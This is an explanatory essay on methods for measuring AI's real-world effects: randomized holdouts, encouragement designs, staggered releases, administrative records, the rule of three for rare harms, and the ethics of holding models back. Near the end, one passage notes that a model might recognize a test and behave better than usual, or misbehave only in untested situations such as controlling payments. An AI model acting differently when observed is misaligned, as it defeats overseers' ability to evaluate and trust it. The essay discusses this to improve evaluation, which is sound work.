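The evaluator METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers by randomly assigning whether they may use it on each task. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both plausible ranges include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable.

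The main reason is that many developers are no longer willing to work without AI for the sake of a comparison. More of them declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

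Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 60% on the other half, for an average saving of 35%. If developers keep half of the second group out of the trial, the trial will measure an average saving of about 27%. This underestimate grows as the tool becomes more useful.

METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks discouraged some people from taking part. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, though it expects this last design to make recruitment even harder.

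Keeping a holdout group on an older model is less demanding for participants than giving them no AI, since nobody has to go back to working by hand. However, it measures only what the new model adds to the old one. To measure the effect of having AI at all, researchers may soon have to rely on data from before most people had it.

### Encouraging use at random

When everyone already has the model, a developer can still randomly choose which users to encourage to try a feature, such as a tutoring mode. In the closest published example, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot, and 17.1% of those patients used it. Among patients who used it because of the offer, the share who had diagnostic tests rose by 16.1 percentage points. The effects on these patients were about five times as large as the average effects of the offer.

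A reminder on a screen would change behaviour much less than an offer of something new. The number of people a study needs grows with the square of that weakness. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a study needs one about 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose a tutoring mode raises users' exam scores by 0.1 SD:

| Extra people the nudge persuades to use it | Average effect | Students needed, both groups together |
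|---|---|---|
| 17 in 100 | 0.017 SD | About 110,000 |
| 5 in 100 | 0.005 SD | About 1.25 million |

Only a large developer could nudge 1.25 million students, and it would not have their exam results. A message inviting students to practise for Friday's test may also prompt some of them to study their textbooks, and researchers would wrongly attribute those gains to the chatbot.

### Release dates that differ

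Google made its AI summaries standard for American users in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones.

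Language is an imprecise proxy for country. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the summaries had affected only American readers, their traffic would have fallen by 12% to 14%. The summaries also reached other countries during 2024, so the true fall among American readers probably lies between that estimate and the fall across English Wikipedia as a whole. A developer knows which country each account is in, so it could remove most of this imprecision by publishing monthly use by country.

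Contracts can stagger adoption too. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms that stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. Each firm's contract review date was set before GitHub launched its AI coding assistant for companies in January 2023. Firms found it easier to buy the assistant at a review than between reviews. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted it than firms still waiting for theirs.

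Monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower a year after the review. Among firms that adopted the assistant because of the review, quarterly hiring fell by an estimated 29%, mostly among junior programmers. The method fails if reviews affect hiring in some other way, such as by prompting budget cuts. Raymond and Dillon checked that review dates made no difference to technical hiring before the assistant existed, or to the hiring of accountants afterwards.

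This design suits frontier models better than one based on release dates by country. Companies buy new models and larger usage allowances through the same contract reviews, so researchers could repeat the study for each generation of models. School districts also sign software contracts.

### Baselines and administrative records

Danish workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used Denmark's monthly earnings records, which go back to 2008, to show that the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. A survey taken only in 2024 would have made it look as though chatbots had raised their pay.

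Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office, which can write to every Dane's digital mailbox. The office invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers and programmers, to answer questions about chatbots, and about 25,000 replied. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to records of earnings and hours up to December 2024 and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Users moved into new occupations more often than non-users.

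The Danish result and the 29% fall in hiring can both be true. The fall amounts to about 16 fewer hires a quarter in a firm of 8,000 people, or 0.2% of its workforce. A study that can only rule out changes in total hours larger than 2% would miss it. Early effects of a new model are more likely to show up in flows, such as hires or enrolments, than in totals.

Few outcomes have a baseline as good as the one for Danish earnings. A developer has records of how people used its last model but not of how well they could write or calculate. Outsiders rarely know a release date in advance, so the practical way to get a baseline is to test people at regular intervals, as Dutch schools did before the pandemic closures. Because the people tested already have the previous model, this baseline can't be used to measure the total effect of AI on them.

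Even with linked records, Humlum and Vestergaard had to assume parallel trends between users and non-users. Linked records would give stronger evidence if a developer assigned access or nudges by lottery and a statistics office, which already holds exam results or earnings, calculated each group's average. Nobody would have to sit an extra test, which would avoid the problem of missing test-takers that weakened the trials in Italy and Nigeria. No developer and government seem to have tried this. The legal powers exist in some places. Stein and colleagues, for example, point to Britain's Digital Economy Act of 2017, which lets the statistics office require businesses to hand over data.

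### Rare harms and the rule of three

All of these designs measure averages, and some of the harms people fear from AI are too rare to change an average. A trial in which nobody comes to harm is still some evidence. Suppose each user has a probability p of suffering a certain harm during the trial. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

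(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. OpenAI's products have about 1.2 billion weekly users, and on that scale the rule gives uncomfortable numbers.

| Users in a one-week trial with no cases | Highest plausible weekly rate | People harmed each week among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
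| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,600 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |

Among 1.2 billion users, a harm that affects one user in a million each week would reach 1,200 people a week, but a one-week trial with 10,000 users would miss it 99 times out of 100. When a trial of n users finds no cases, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the harm's rate at about 3 ÷ n. The rule assumes that researchers notice every case. If they notice half, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ n.

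Many serious harms, such as mental health crises, also happen to people who do not use the model, so researchers have to detect an increase in their rate. If 10 people in a million would have a crisis each week without the model and the model adds one more, a one-week trial would need about 165 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the largest developers have enough users for such a trial, and they would have to put a large share of them in the holdout group. For harms this rare, reports of individual cases are likely to remain the main source of evidence, even though they depend on who notices and reports a case.

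### Effects on people who do not use the model

In the browser experiment, people who lost Google's summaries were as satisfied with their searches as people who kept them. The summaries harmed websites, which lost visitors but were not in either group. A developer that measured only the effects on its own users would have missed this harm.

In Denmark, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had brought them new work. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% did, and most of the new work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI. Comparing users with non-users cancels out any effect the two groups share, which Humlum and Vestergaard call the "missing intercept". They argue that it must be small for earnings, because chatbots should affect non-users only if they first change users' own earnings or jobs, and they did not. The argument is weaker if employers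 stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, whether or not they had adopted it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would hide an effect.

A two-stage lottery can measure some spillovers. Researchers draw lots to decide which schools get the model for 20% of their students and which for 80%, then choose the students by lot as well. If students without the model do worse in the 80% schools than in the 20% schools, the difference is a spillover. The design only measures effects that stay inside a school, so it cannot detect a change in what employers across a country expect of school-leavers.

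### Models that change during the study

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows programmers at one company through three releases of Anthropic's Claude models in about half a year. The researchers estimated what each release added for AI users compared with colleagues who did not use AI that month. None of the three estimates was statistically significant, partly because the comparison group had almost no one left in it. After the last release, only 36 developers had any month without AI.

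The products available to users also change. Microsoft's engineers began using two command-line coding agents in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the rollout, reports that its data collection ended on 29 April and that the company announced shortly afterwards that most engineers would lose one of the two, Claude Code.

A developer could keep a random group of users permanently one release behind and measure the average effect, across successive releases, of having the newest model instead of the one before it. The estimate would stay useful after any single model was retired, but it would describe past releases, and a model with a new kind of ability could have a different effect.

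### Misuse, and models that recognize a test

Trials that assign access to a model by lottery are poorly suited to measuring misuse such as fraud. Someone planning a fraud won't volunteer, a participant assigned the old model can open a second account or use a competitor's model, and the victims are in neither group. Researchers can instead ask willing volunteers to attempt a harmless version of the task with and without AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls these uplift studies and mentions that some AI developers have used them to test whether language models make people better at planning biological attacks. Uplift studies estimate how much a model would help someone who tried, but not how many people will try.

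Safety researchers also worry that a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. This is less likely in field trials, because ordinary users send ordinary requests and little in the conversation reveals the trial. But the rule of three assumes that trial users meet the same conditions as everyone else will later. If a model misbehaves only in situations that a small trial never produces, such as when it controls a company's payments, adding more users of the same kind does not lower the risk.

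### Harms too large to wait for

All of these designs rely on outcome data, so they can detect harm only after some people have been harmed. That is tolerable when the harm is a slightly lower exam score and a school can change course next term, but not when a single case would be a disaster.

Suppose one user in 100 million would use a new model to cause a mass-casualty attack. A trial with 10,000 users has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, so it would almost certainly end without an attack. Release to 1.2 billion users would reach about 12 of them. A small first phase limits harms that grow with the number of users, but for this kind of risk the decision has to rest on tests and safeguards in place before the release.

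### Is it acceptable to hold a model back?

Holdout groups raise an ethical objection, that they deny people something useful, often without telling them, and a commercial one, that customers resent them and leave. In April 2026, Anthropic showed some new customers that its $20-a-month plan no longer included Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's head of growth described this as a test on around 2% of new sign-ups. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reports that Anthropic reversed it after public criticism. The test concerned pricing rather than effects, and customers were already annoyed about other things, but it suggests how customers would react to a badly explained holdout.

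Developers already withhold new products from some people. Microsoft capped Copilot licences, Google's summaries reached Europe months after America, and some divisions at Microsoft got Claude Code before others. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and GitHub were also restricting services or pausing sign-ups to save computing power. In each case some people had to wait, but they usually weren't chosen in a way that allowed a fair comparison with those who had access. Allocating the same places by lottery would allow that comparison and leave the same number of people waiting.

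The ethical objection also assumes that people lose something by waiting. Ministries assumed this about laptops, but an evaluation of Peru's lottery found no gain in test scores. Students in Turkey who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot learned less than those who had only their textbooks. When nobody knows whether a tool helps, allocating it by lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served.

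A phased release usually lasts weeks, though, so it justifies a short delay but not a holdout group that lasts for two school years. For that, researchers would need volunteers who know what they are giving up and receive something in return. A developer may also have a safety reason to choose who gets access first, such as letting security researchers fix weaknesses before a risky model reaches anyone else. A lottery across all users would defeat that purpose, but the developer could still use one within each later group.
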